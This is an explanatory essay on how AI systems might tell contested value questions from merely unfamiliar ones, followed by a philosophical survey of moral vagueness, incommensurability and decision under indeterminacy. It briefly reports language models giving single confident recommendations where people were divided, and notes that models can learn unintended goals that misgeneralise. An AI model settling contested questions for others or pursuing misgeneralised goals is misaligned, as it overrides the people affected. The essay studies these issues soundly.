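# Telling contested value questions apart from unfamiliar ones in AI decision-making

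## What separates an unfamiliar choice from a contested one?

A choice is unfamiliar to an AI system when it looks unlike the examples engineers used to train the system. It is contested when human values give no clear answer. The difference matters because one proposal in AI safety is that a system should stop at contested choices and ask a person. To do that, the system must first recognise them, and the easiest sign for engineers to measure is unfamiliarity. But familiar choices can be contested, as with abortion, which people have argued about for generations, and an unfamiliar choice, such as whether to use a new kind of bolt, may trouble nobody.

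### How a system learns values from human judgments

Nobody has managed to write human values down as a complete list of rules, so developers collect judgments instead. Typically, an annotator, a person whose judgments become training data, sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores how good any output or action is. Training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The developers then adjust the main system until its own outputs score well.

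Annotators often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models acting as annotators on BeaverTails, a collection of safety judgments, and found that any two of them gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the examples. People probably disagree more, since earlier studies found AI annotators more uniform than human ones on safety tasks. Developers still usually reduce the answers to one label per example. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) criticises this because lasting disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in what people are labelling.

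The training examples come from a mixture of situations, called the training distribution, in which refund requests may be common and quarrels over a will rare. A situation or option is novel to the extent that it differs from those examples, so its novelty depends on which examples we mean. A choice can therefore be novel for only part of a system. For example, a language model trained on much of the internet has processed many stories about simulated dead people, but the reward model that shaped its behaviour may never have scored one.

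Some unfamiliar cases are unavoidable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, acknowledges that real use has a long tail of unusual cases that no training process can cover. A reward model scores these cases too, because it produces a score for any input.

### Why a designer would want the system to ask

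OpenAI rejects the idea that a clever enough system could work out the right answer to an ethical question by itself, as it often can in mathematics. It argues that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. If that is right, more capable models will not make the problem go away. A system that picks an answer anyway settles the matter for other people, and if millions of them use it, it does so in the same way for all of them.

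A choice has value ambiguity when human values, as far as they are known, do not settle it, whatever the reason. Contested questions, on which informed people give conflicting value judgments, are one form of this. But a person can also be torn over a very familiar choice without anyone else disagreeing. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang gives examples such as whether to become a physician or an architect and whether to live in the country or the city. She proposes that machines which choose for people should recognise such hard choices and bring a human in.

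The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between deferring, where a system hands the decision to a human, and asking for clarification, where it keeps the decision and seeks the missing information. In both cases, the system needs a rule for when to interrupt. If the rule is wrong, the system can miss a case, making a contested choice as if it were settled, or raise a false alarm, referring a settled choice to a person.

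False alarms cause problems too, though they may look harmless next to missed cases. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". They also expect the vast majority of the models' work to be everyday tasks, such as coding and writing, that involve no basic conflict of values. A rule that flags even a small share of those tasks will produce many pointless questions, and people who get pointless questions all day tend to start approving everything.

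### Four choices

Both properties come in degrees, but a table with two rows and two columns is enough to show that neither implies the other.

| | Settled | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Refunding a customer who returns an unopened kettle, with the receipt, inside the shop's time limit | Telling a dying relative how bad the outlook is when the family has asked for silence |
| **Unfamiliar** | Using a newly developed alloy for a bridge bolt | Running a simulated copy of a dead person, built from the messages and recordings that person left |

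Doctors and families have long had to decide how much to tell a dying patient, and they still disagree. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 737 patients, members of the public and health workers in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. About nine in ten wanted a patient to hear the diagnosis. But patients were split on whether a physician should withhold information at a family member's request, with 51% against and 43% in favour. Telling the patient about a poor prognosis was supported by 36% of patients, 25% of the public and only 7% of health workers. Practice elsewhere is also mixed. In *Ethical Dilemmas Among Oncology Nurses in China*, a survey of 373 nurses, 44% reported giving the full prognosis to families and 20% to patients.

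These numbers also show that disagreement is about particular choices, not whole topics. Within a single bedside conversation, there is near agreement on naming the disease but wide disagreement about obeying the family's request. In reproductive medicine, Gallup also found that Americans widely accept in-vitro fertilisation but divide 49% to 43% over destroying the leftover frozen embryos. A system that had learned only which topics are controversial would misjudge one choice in each pair.

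The bridge bolt is new, but everyone wants the bridge to stand, and the open questions concern strength, fatigue and corrosion. How much to spend on extra safety is a value question, but engineering codes have mostly settled it before a new alloy appears. Human cloning suggests that a moral question can also be new without being contested. Cloning a person is still only a prospect, and in May 2026 Gallup found that 9% of American adults considered it morally acceptable and 86% considered it wrong. The share accepting it has stayed between 7% and 16% in every poll since 2001. Americans are more divided on abortion, one of the most familiar questions in their politics. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 49% considered it acceptable and 41% wrong in the same year. For doctor-assisted suicide, the Miami Herald gave Gallup's figures as 49% and 45%. The Washington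 Times (2026) reported a sample of 1,001 people and a margin of error of four points, so that gap is too small to distinguish from an even split.

Polls are a rough guide, because the definition of "contested" refers to informed people and a telephone sample also includes uninformed ones. Results also depend on how the question is asked and how the answers are counted. Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) reports that 63% have no moral problem with patients ending their lives with a doctor's help, which suggests less division than Gallup's result. But Pew's summary figures combine people who call a practice acceptable with people who say it is not a moral issue, whereas Gallup's cloning tables count the second answer only when someone volunteers it. Anyone who wants a system to flag contested choices has to decide how to word the question and how large a minority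 counts as a dispute. Any sensible decision will distinguish a 9–86 split from a 49–45 split, but the classification of many cases in between will depend on the wording and threshold chosen.

Digitally recreating a dead person is both unfamiliar and contested. *Reviving the Dead in the Digital World*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to read one of two stories about a woman who could be digitally recreated. She had consented in one story but not in the other. Consent significantly raised acceptance, but many respondents found the practice unacceptable even when she had consented. So the dispute depends only partly on consent, a fact that an AI system could look up.

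The table separates two relations. A choice is unfamiliar when a body of data contains few examples like it, and contested when a group of people disagree about it. A developer can make end-of-life conversations familiar to a model by adding ten thousand of them to the training set, but the patients in Jeddah would still be split 51 to 43.

Unfamiliar and contested choices also need different remedies. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) observes that the instruction "complex cases go to a human" leaves complexity undefined, and argues that a rule for passing cases upward should state what the human is there to resolve. The alloy case needs a measurement, which calls for a materials engineer or a fatigue test. The case of the dying relative may need someone to find out what the patient wants or, if that isn't possible, someone with the standing to make a judgment. An alert that reports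 only "this is unusual" doesn't show which kind of help is needed. It may also bring in someone who can't help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains that the best rule for deferring picks the cases where the person is likely to do better, rather than those where the model is least certain.

### What flagging the unfamiliar would catch

If a system referred every unfamiliar choice to a person, how well it did would depend on how often choices are both unfamiliar and contested. An example with invented numbers shows this.

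Suppose a system faces 10,000 choices, of which 500 are unfamiliar and 300 are contested, including 40 that are both. It tries to catch the contested choices by flagging the unfamiliar ones, and we assume it detects unfamiliar choices perfectly, which no real system does. Only 40 of its 500 flags (8%) mark contested choices, and the other 460 are false alarms. It also misses the 260 contested choices that are familiar, which are 87% of those it was supposed to catch.

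In this example, an unfamiliar choice is roughly three times as likely to be contested as a familiar one. If the two properties were unrelated, about 15 of the 500 unfamiliar choices (3%) would be contested, but 40 are. This correlation is still nearly useless for telling which choices are contested, because familiar choices so outnumber unfamiliar ones that most contested choices are familiar.

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the failure. The detector sorts 9,280 of the 10,000 choices correctly, or about 93%, while a system that never asked anyone a question would score 97%.

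With everything else fixed, if *b* choices are both unfamiliar and contested, the share of flags that are right is *b*/500 and the share of contested choices missed is 1 − *b*/300.

| Choices both unfamiliar and contested | Flags that are right | False alarms | Contested choices missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (no correlation) | 3% | 485 | 95% |
| 40 (weak) | 8% | 460 | 87% |
| 240 (strong) | 48% | 260 | 20% |
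| 300 (every contested choice is unfamiliar) | 60% | 200 | 0% |

When 240 choices are both unfamiliar and contested, flagging unfamiliar choices works reasonably well. About half the questions the system asks are worth asking, and four in five contested choices reach a person. The case against using novelty as a stand-in for value ambiguity therefore has to rest on how often the two occur together among the choices a given system meets. It isn't enough to show that they are different concepts, because one thing can be a useful sign of another, as smoke is of fire.

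How often unfamiliar choices are also contested is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect either a large or a small overlap. New technologies arrive before people have had time to form shared rules about them, which would increase the overlap. But the disputes that matter most to people tend to be the ones that never went away. Decades of argument over a question leave a huge amount of text for a system to train on, which makes the contested question familiar. The overlap also depends on the setting. An assistant in a hospital will face old disputes every day, while one that helps design new reproductive technologies may face mostly new ones. A correlation measured in one of these settings is weak evidence about the other.

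### Two errors

The weaker the correlation between unfamiliar and contested choices, the more room there is for two errors. One is to treat unfamiliar choices as contested, which grows out of an old and natural idea in AI safety. The essay *Ambiguity Detection* starts from classifiers that can answer "I don't know" for inputs far outside their training set, and suggests that a general solution could give us agents that reliably know when to ask for clarification. This is reasonable for the essay's own example of telling burritos from everything else, because the category may need explaining when an object is unlike any earlier burrito. But a value question can need explaining just as much when it closely resembles the training data, and procedures that score inputs for unfamiliarity won't necessarily flag it.

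The other error is to treat a question as settled when people dispute it or the system has misunderstood it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how language models and people decide who should receive a donated kidney. Where people expressed indecision, the models failed to do so in more than 75% of their responses, and they tended to give a single recommendation even when people persistently disagreed. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, but they still did not match people on when it was appropriate. Misunderstanding is harder to spot because there may be no dispute to detect. OpenAI notes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. In such a situation, the system may give a high score to something other than what everyone agrees should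 happen.

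## In what ways can a question of value be unsettled?

Most patients in the Jeddah survey had a definite view on whether a doctor should keep quiet at the family's request, and the question was contested because their views conflicted. But a choice can also be unsettled for one person thinking alone. She may lack the facts, or have all the facts and still not know what is right, or face a question that has no right answer. These cases look much the same from the outside because she hesitates in each, but different things would help her.

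### Missing facts and missing moral answers

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, J. Robert G. Williams starts from a familiar kind of doubt. Some time ago you told Mary that you would vote for her as party president, and you have since learned that her rival, Fred, has much better policies. You believe that people must always keep their promises, but you can't remember whether you promised or only sounded encouraging. If you promised, you ought to vote for Mary, and if you didn't, you can vote for Fred. Your values are clear, but you are missing an ordinary fact that a recording of the conversation would supply.

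Williams then changes the case so that you remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were borderline too drunk to commit yourself. You know everything relevant that happened that evening, but those facts don't settle whether you promised. A recording wouldn't help, because you already remember everything it would play back.

Being unsure about a question is not enough to make it indeterminate. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, gives the example of not knowing how much cash is in your wallet. Nobody would call the amount vague, because you could open the wallet and count. Gamester suggests that people who think a matter is indeterminate also think no inquiry could resolve it.

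Sometimes only moral inquiry could help. Williams imagines Alpha, who can step into a virtual-reality simulation of her perfect life. We may know exactly what will happen to her, including that her friends will be figments of the program, and still not know whether this would be good for her. By contrast, if a button will either give everyone a nasty headache or put good food on the table, we know which outcome is better but not which will happen. If there is a correct answer about how much real friends matter, not knowing it is moral ignorance. Learning more about the simulator wouldn't resolve it, but a good argument about what makes a life go well might.

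### Vague moral terms

Moral indeterminacy is the absence of any fact that settles a moral question. Williams divides it into two families, one of which comes from the terms in the moral code. For example, a rule against breaking promises uses the term "promise", which is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. The terms "killing", "innocent" and "person" in a rule against killing innocent people are also vague.

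Rewriting the code in perfectly precise words wouldn't remove the problem, because people make promises, contracts and laws in ordinary language. If someone promises their family not to work at weekends, the vagueness of "work" becomes a moral matter, because it's unclear whether answering one email breaks the promise. A contract to install a water pipe safely raises the same problem with "safely". Williams observes that almost any vague word can cause moral indeterminacy once somebody puts it in a promise.

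The usual evidence that a term is vague is a sorites series, a row of cases in which each differs from the next by almost nothing. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, builds a moral one around a human zygote growing in an artificial incubator:

1. It is permissible to end the life of a single-cell zygote rather than the life of a cat.
2. If this is permissible at one moment, it is still permissible a millisecond later.
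3. The zygote develops continuously into a three-year-old child.
4. Therefore, it is permissible to end the life of a three-year-old child rather than the life of a cat.

The conclusion is unacceptable. But anyone who blames the second step seems to be saying that killing becomes wrong at one particular millisecond.

People who believe that a zygote has full moral status will reject the first step, so this series is itself disputed. Other series don't have this problem. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) considers someone who can rescue either a friend or a group of strangers. Choosing the friend is permissible if the group is small and wrong if it is very large, but no exact number seems to mark the limit. Thirteen strangers might be a borderline case. Gamester repeats an example from Miriam Schoenfield about Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a city park. He may look away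 for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for thirty seconds, or thirty-one.

The ends of these series are clear, and only a stretch in the middle is unsettled. A system that flagged every decision involving the word "permissible" would therefore ask about many clear cases.

Some philosophers doubt that moral questions are ever indeterminate. One could hold, for example, that our familiar rules only approximate a perfectly precise moral code. Williams considers sorites series an effective rebuttal, because such a sceptic has to explain away every one.

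### Values without an exchange rate

The other kind of moral indeterminacy comes from how values combine. In Williams's example, you can give a bag of goods either to a charity for homeless people or to an arts charity. You may know exactly how much good each would do with it. But relieving suffering and fostering art are different kinds of good, and there may be no fact about how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

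The same two values can give an easy choice or an unsettled one, depending on the amounts. Suppose the bag would pay for either 20 nights of shelter or 100 hours of art classes. Suppose also that an hour of classes is worth between 0.1 and 0.3 nights of shelter, and that no single rate in that range is the correct one. The classes are then worth anywhere from 10 to 30 nights, so it is unsettled whether they are worth more than the 20 nights of shelter. If the bag paid for 250 hours instead, the classes would be worth at least 25 nights, so they would be the better choice at every rate. If it paid for only 50 hours, they would be worth at most 15 nights, so the shelter would be the better choice at every rate.

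According to Elson in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, vague exchange rates are everywhere. A department hiring a philosopher may count research as exactly one-third of a candidate's merit, but the figure is often arbitrary. The department needs some number to add up the scores, and nothing about philosophy makes a third more correct than 35%.

### The small improvement test

When neither of two options seems better, it is natural to conclude that they are equally good. A simple test shows that this is often wrong. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, call the reasoning behind it the most influential argument for incommensurability, a relation between two options of which neither is better and which are not equally good. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), runs the test on lemon sorbet and apple pie:

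1. You taste both. They are delicious in very different ways, and you judge that neither tastes better to you.
2. You add whipped cream to the pie, which now tastes better than it did before.
3. You compare the improved pie with the sorbet, and still judge that neither tastes better.
4. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally good, anything better than the plain pie would also have been better than the sorbet. The improved pie isn't, so they were not equally good.

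So the plain pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. A small improvement breaks a real tie. If you have to choose between two ten-pound notes and someone tapes a penny to one of them, you take that one.

Chang picks desserts because you are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, so it is hard to blame the result on missing information. The same pattern appears in bigger choices. In Elson's version, Katie, who lives in Sweden, must choose between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Canada and a cheaper one to the beaches of Florida. Neither seems better overall. If they were equally good, adding five kronor (about 50 euro cents) to the price of the polar bear trip would make Florida the better holiday, which is hard to believe.

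Step 4 of the test relies on transitivity, the principle that lets us carry "better than" across a tie. The conclusion gives up completeness, the principle that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, objects that we can't decide which principle to abandon from the judgments about pie and sorbet, unless we already have some independent reason to prefer transitivity. This is a fair point about how much the test proves alone. However, the three main explanations of its result all keep transitivity, and they disagree about how the pie and the sorbet are related.

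### Broome's explanation: "better than" is vague

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome compares "better than" with "redder than". His example sets a reddish orange against a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Colours near the red end are definitely redder than the orange and colours near the purple end are definitely not, with borderline colours in between. Broome treats a vague term as a set of precise versions, called sharpenings. A claim is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening.

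In the charity example, each exchange rate between 0.1 and 0.3 is a sharpening. The art classes are better at every rate above 0.2 and worse at every rate below it. If we add one hour to the arts option's 100, the tipping point moves from 0.2 to about 0.198. Slightly more of the sharpenings now favour art, but nowhere near all of them. So a small improvement strengthens the case for an option without settling which is better, as with the whipped cream. On this view, we should say that neither dessert is *definitely* better.

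Broome once had an argument that would have ruled out every rival explanation, based on what he calls the collapsing principle: if Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is not definitely false that Alf is better than Beth, then Alf is definitely better. Elson describes a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Alf and Beth are philosophers who match in everything that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is unclear whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, yet Alf isn't definitely better than Beth. Broome now accepts a similar counterexample from Elson and concedes that the principle is not always true.

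Elson thinks the vagueness view doesn't need a new relation between options. We already need vague comparisons, for instance to describe two men who are balding in different patterns, and these comparisons produce the result of the test. Anyone who wants to add a new relation therefore has to show what vagueness fails to explain.

In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Chang argues that hard choices can't be a matter of vagueness. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and there is nothing left to find out. But if you can't decide between investment banking and interior design, stipulating that banking is the better career leaves the question as open as it was before.

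Defenders of vagueness reply that the remaining doubt is only unease, which is natural when the stakes are high and other people might have stipulated differently. Chang answers that the question also stays open when little is at stake, as when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings. Another reply is that vagueness about value may differ from ordinary vagueness in this respect. Chang objects that vagueness itself would then explain nothing.

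The promise to Mary does give the second reply some force. That case is clearly vague, yet announcing that your ambiguous words counted as a promise would do little to end your worry about how to vote. The leftover question may be a feature of moral vagueness generally. If so, it is weaker evidence for a new relation than Chang supposes.

### Chang's explanation: the options are on a par

Chang holds that two comparable options can be related in four ways, the three that most people assume plus parity. She distinguishes the relations by whether the difference between the options favours one of them and whether it has any size.

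| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Does it have any size? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

The sorbet and the pie give very different pleasures, so the difference between them is not zero. But both are in the same range of pleasure overall, and the difference doesn't make either one better. Adding a dollop of cream improves the pie but leaves it in that range, so it is still on a par with the sorbet. Parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next as equality does. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, but the pie with cream is better than the plain one.

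Someone might accept the test and conclude that the options can't be compared. Chang answers with the chaining argument, which Andersson and Herlitz explain with a novelist and a poet. If we make the novelist slightly worse in one respect and keep repeating this, we end up with a terrible novelist. The poet is clearly better than the terrible novelist, so the two are comparable. A tiny change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Working back up the chain, the original novelist must therefore be comparable with the poet too.

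Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this is a sorites series in disguise. The claim that one tiny step never makes the difference led from the zygote to the three-year-old, and it is no more trustworthy when the vague term is "comparable". Chang replies that being comparable means standing in one of the four relations, so "comparable" can be vague only if at least one of those relations is vague. She adds that she relies on the tiny-step principle only in certain cases. But she also accepts that hard choices can involve vagueness, so it is difficult to be sure that a given chain is free of it. Her objection about stipulation seems the stronger part of her case.

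Even if parity exists, it doesn't replace vagueness, and the two can occur separately or together. Dougherty imagines a series of less and less creative Michelangelos, each compared with Mozart. Mozart is eventually clearly more creative, but there is no sharp point in the series where this becomes true, so "on a par" has borderline cases of its own. The zygote series also contains vagueness, but it has no obvious pair of values to weigh against each other.

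On Chang's account, a person whose reasons are on a par can commit to one of the options. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the financial security of a legal career, and so give herself a new reason to choose law. She may instead drift into law because it is the easiest option. Broome doubts that commitments are enough, since the values a person creates for herself still have to be weighed against her other values, and she may face the same kind of choice again.

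### The epistemicist explanation: a hidden sharp fact

Epistemicists think the apparent gap comes from our ignorance. Forrester (2022), in *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, argues that for any two good things, one is better or they are exactly equally good, whether or not we can tell. In the charity example, there would be one true exchange rate. If it were 0.17, the art classes would be worth 17 nights and the shelter would be the better choice, though we might never know it. In the dessert test, at least one of the judgments that neither option tastes better would be false. Part of Forrester's argument is that epistemicism is simpler, because rival views add structure to value that their defenders then have to explain.

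The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives the best-known explanation of why we couldn't find out where the line is. As Williams explains this view, the exact boundary of a word like "blue" depends on how a whole community uses the word, and it would move if that usage changed slightly. Someone who guesses that blue stops after colour patch 545 may be right, but could so easily have been wrong that the guess doesn't count as knowledge.

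This answer works less well for moral words. If usage fixed the boundary of "wrong", a person could settle a borderline moral decision by asking a linguistic anthropologist how the neighbours use the word, which Dougherty presents as a serious challenge. Gamester adds that two communities that apply "wrong" to very different acts seem to disagree about what is wrong. If each community's usage fixed its own meaning, they would only mean different things by the word.

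An epistemicist can reply that moral words work more like "orangutan" than like "blue". On one view, "orangutan" refers to a biological kind whose limits don't depend on how we talk, and our methods may be too crude to locate those limits exactly. If there are such moral kinds, the anthropologist is irrelevant and the two communities really do disagree. This reply deals with the problem about usage, but it still has the strange implication that a microscopic difference between two embryos could make killing one permissible and killing the other wrong, though nobody could use that fact to decide what to do.

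### Why agreement is not the same as being settled

Two people who disagree about abortion may each be certain. Neither thinks she is missing an argument or looking at a borderline case. Their disagreement makes the question contested, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer, because one of them may be mistaken.

Agreement can also mislead. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature, and most free Greeks of his time took slavery for granted. A system that learned values from their judgments would have found very little dispute about whether one person may own another. Part of the problem is that it would have left out slaves, who would have answered differently. But even a consensus that includes everyone can be wrong, and a later generation may overturn it. Gallup found that 86% of Americans think human cloning is wrong. That is good evidence that cloning is not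 contested in the United States today, but much weaker evidence about whether it is wrong.

People can also agree that a case is borderline. Dougherty describes Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing his interest in string. Two people who wonder whether Cornelius is still a kitten will probably soon agree that he is an in-between case. They haven't settled whether he is a kitten, but they don't disagree about anything. Some philosophers think that some apparent moral disagreement is like this. However, if we made a hundred people choose between "kitten" and "not a kitten", they might well split evenly, and the results would look just like a dispute.

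Some disputes about values rest on a factual error. Two people may have opposite views of capital punishment only because one believes that it deters murder and the other doesn't. Better evidence about deterrence could end their argument without either of them changing their values. Dougherty notes that other moral disputes come from partiality or ideology, which evidence is less likely to shift. Counting the people on each side doesn't show whether a dispute comes from factual error, partiality or ideology, or is a conflict between informed people who value different things.

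### What would resolve each kind

A choice can be unsettled in several ways at once. A family deciding what to tell a dying relative may not know what she wants to hear, may be unsure how to weigh honesty against comfort, and may include a brother and sister who are certain of opposite answers. Asking the relative would solve the first problem and might resolve the others, so it makes sense to look for missing facts first.

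The other remedies have limits. A stipulation works best when someone with the authority to make it does so in advance, as when a law sets the age of adulthood at 18. Stipulating after the fact that you never promised Mary anything looks like an excuse. Only the person whose choice it is can make the commitment. A fair procedure, such as a vote or a hearing before a judge, can decide what happens next without showing which side was right, and it may give the losing side reason to accept the result.

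The table follows Broome for the two charities and Chang for the two careers, though Broome would apply his account to both choices and Chang would apply hers to both. An epistemicist would say that both choices have answers we can't discover.

| Why the choice is unsettled | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of ordinary facts | You can't remember whether you promised to vote for Mary | Facts, such as a recording or a witness |
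| Moral ignorance | You know what the simulation will be like for Alpha, but not whether it would be good for her | Moral argument |
| Vagueness of a moral term | You remember every word you said to Mary, and still can't say whether it was a promise | A stipulation, preferably made in advance |
| Indeterminacy in how values combine | Your bag of goods could pay for nights of shelter or for art classes | A stipulated exchange rate, from someone entitled to set it |
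| Incommensurability, understood as parity | You could become a lawyer or a philosopher | A commitment by the person choosing |
| Disagreement between people who are each sure | One person is certain that abortion is wrong, and another that it is acceptable | Facts or moral argument if one side has made an error, and otherwise a fair procedure |

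## Does it matter whether the answer is unknown or does not exist?

Suppose you have to vote in a party election tomorrow, and you don't know whether you promised Mary your vote. You may have forgotten what you said, or you may remember every word, but your words were a borderline case of promising. Different things would resolve these two doubts, but if neither is resolved by morning, you will still have to vote for somebody. Should you reason the same way in both cases?

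### Treating both as uncertainty

The simplest answer is no. Under standard decision theory, people who are unsure of the facts should compare the expected values of their possible actions. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If doubt about a borderline case is just more doubt of this kind, the same calculation applies, and the source of the doubt matters no more than whether it comes from a bad memory or an unreliable witness.

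Williams examines this proposal with a numerical example. One action leads to an outcome worth 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and whether the condition holds is borderline. The condition might be that the action keeps a promise. The other action is worth 0.8. If you divide your confidence evenly between the two possibilities, the first action is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so you should choose the second.

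This sum treats the doubt as factual, as if you knew what matters but not which situation you were in. You could equally say that you know exactly what the outcome will be like but not how much it is worth. That would make the doubt normative, and Williams thinks that only factual doubts should be averaged. On his view, the first action would be worth either 1 or 0, and you couldn't tell which. You ought to choose it if it is worth 1 and reject it if it is worth 0, so you can't know what you ought to do.

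Someone who averages over moral doubts as well as factual ones gets 0.5 either way, so whether the doubt is moral or factual matters only to people who treat the two differently. Williams leans towards calling it factual, because you know the moral rule and are only unsure how to apply it. But he admits that a person who knows everything about an outcome except its value seems ignorant about value, and he knows of no compelling argument on either side.

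The probability of 0.5 is also open to question. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that you shouldn't always force a best guess about whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely. A range of probabilities is a common way to model having no best guess. If your confidence that the condition holds ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, so does the expected value of the first action, and you can't say whether it is above 0.8. This can happen with ordinary factual questions too, so the lack of a precise probability doesn't show that a question has no answer.

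### Wondering about a question with no answer

Someone who is unsure whether it rained last night can wonder about it, look for puddles and hope that it did. Williams objects that these responses seem out of place once you know that a question has no answer. If no fact settles whether you made a promise, more evidence can't reveal an answer, and it is hard to see what being 50% confident would mean.

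Epistemicists reply that the question has an answer, because a hidden line separates promising from not promising. If they are right, it makes sense to be 50% confident and to wonder about the answer. But that doesn't make it worth looking for evidence, because they also hold that no evidence could locate the line. Epistemicists and their opponents should therefore give you the same advice about whether to spend the night investigating.

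Williams also doubts that usage could fix where such a line falls for moral words. An epistemicist might answer that usage can move the line only slightly. Williams replies that two communities which differed only over borderline cases would still seem to disagree about what is permissible.

He sees more promise in a theory that Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron apply to the future. On this theory, the world may not yet have settled whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but we can still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. This would support reducing indeterminacy to uncertainty without needing a hidden line. However, the question about the trains will be settled tomorrow, whereas nothing will ever settle whether you promised.

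The reduction has another problem when values clash, as they do between the homeless charity and the arts charity. If you decide by expected value, you may give to either charity only if the two are exactly tied, and the small improvement test suggests they aren't. So even someone who accepts the reduction for vague promises has a reason to reject it for clashes of value.

### Changing the logic

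Classical logic says that every claim is either true or false. Nonclassical theories allow borderline claims to be neither, both, or true to some degree. Williams uses the example of a bower bird to show how these theories affect decisions. The bird values an outcome by the number of blue objects in it. It can peck right and gain one blue object, or peck left and gain two borderline blue ones. Suppose it counts the objects for which "this is blue" is *true*.

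| View of borderline claims | What pecking left adds | What pecking right adds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Both true and false | 2 | 1 | Left |
| True to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | Left |
| True to degree 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | Right |

The bird has a definite best choice in every row, even though "blue" is still vague. In the earlier numerical case, a similar rule would make the borderline outcome worth 0 on the first view and 1 on the second. But what you should do now depends on a theory of logic, which is a problem. If breaking a promise is wrong only when it is true that you are breaking one, you may vote for Fred on the first view but not on the second. The method also doesn't extend easily to the two charities, where the exchange rate is unsettled.

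These theories therefore still need a rule for actions whose permissibility is itself indeterminate. Williams argues that people who hold either of the first two views should allow all such actions, because "do neither" is useless advice to someone who has to act. But suppose you promised the bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon, but it is unclear how a rule that allows both can explain why.

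Degrees of truth work better for the spoon, because you can choose whichever action is permissible to the highest degree. Williams prefers this view to the other two, but he concedes that a similar rule fails for ordinary uncertainty. For example, a doctor might have three drugs. One will partly relieve her patient's illness. Of the other two, one will cure him and one will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. She knows that the first drug isn't the best of the three, so if she followed a rule of choosing the drug most likely to be best, she would give him one of the other two and risk killing him.

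### Making up your mind

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops an account that can keep classical logic but gives up averaging. He borrows a machine called the Cabinet from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha walks in, someone called Omega walks out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Before Alpha goes in, a broker makes him an offer. If he pays about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, and would otherwise spend the money on a party. Williams gives the results these values:

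| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha and producing someone else, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. In the indeterminate version, Alpha is Omega on some precise versions ("sharpenings") of "same person" and not on others. Williams considers a rule that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, which permits any action that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. Caprice also permits either action in the earlier numerical case, because the borderline outcome is worth more than 0.8 if the condition holds and less otherwise.

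Caprice can forbid compromises that expected value would recommend. Suppose a patient is on the borderline between life and death, and doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or nothing. With invented numbers:

| | If the patient is alive | If the patient is dead | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | +10 | −6 | +2 |
| Cheap treatment | +7 | −1 | +3 |
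| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctors merely don't know whether the patient is alive, the cheap treatment is the best bet. But if there is no fact of the matter, Caprice forbids it, because it isn't best in either column. Williams accepts this strange result, but someone who would still choose the cheap treatment has a reason to doubt Caprice.

Caprice specifies which choices are open, and Williams's mind-making account describes what happens when you make one. If you vote for Mary, you resolve to treat words like yours as a promise in future too, and by doing so you judge that they were one. You had no better reason for this judgement than for the opposite one, but anyone who says you should have voted for Fred has to assume that you didn't promise, which is equally groundless. So no one can criticise your choice from a neutral position, though this doesn't make it definitely right.

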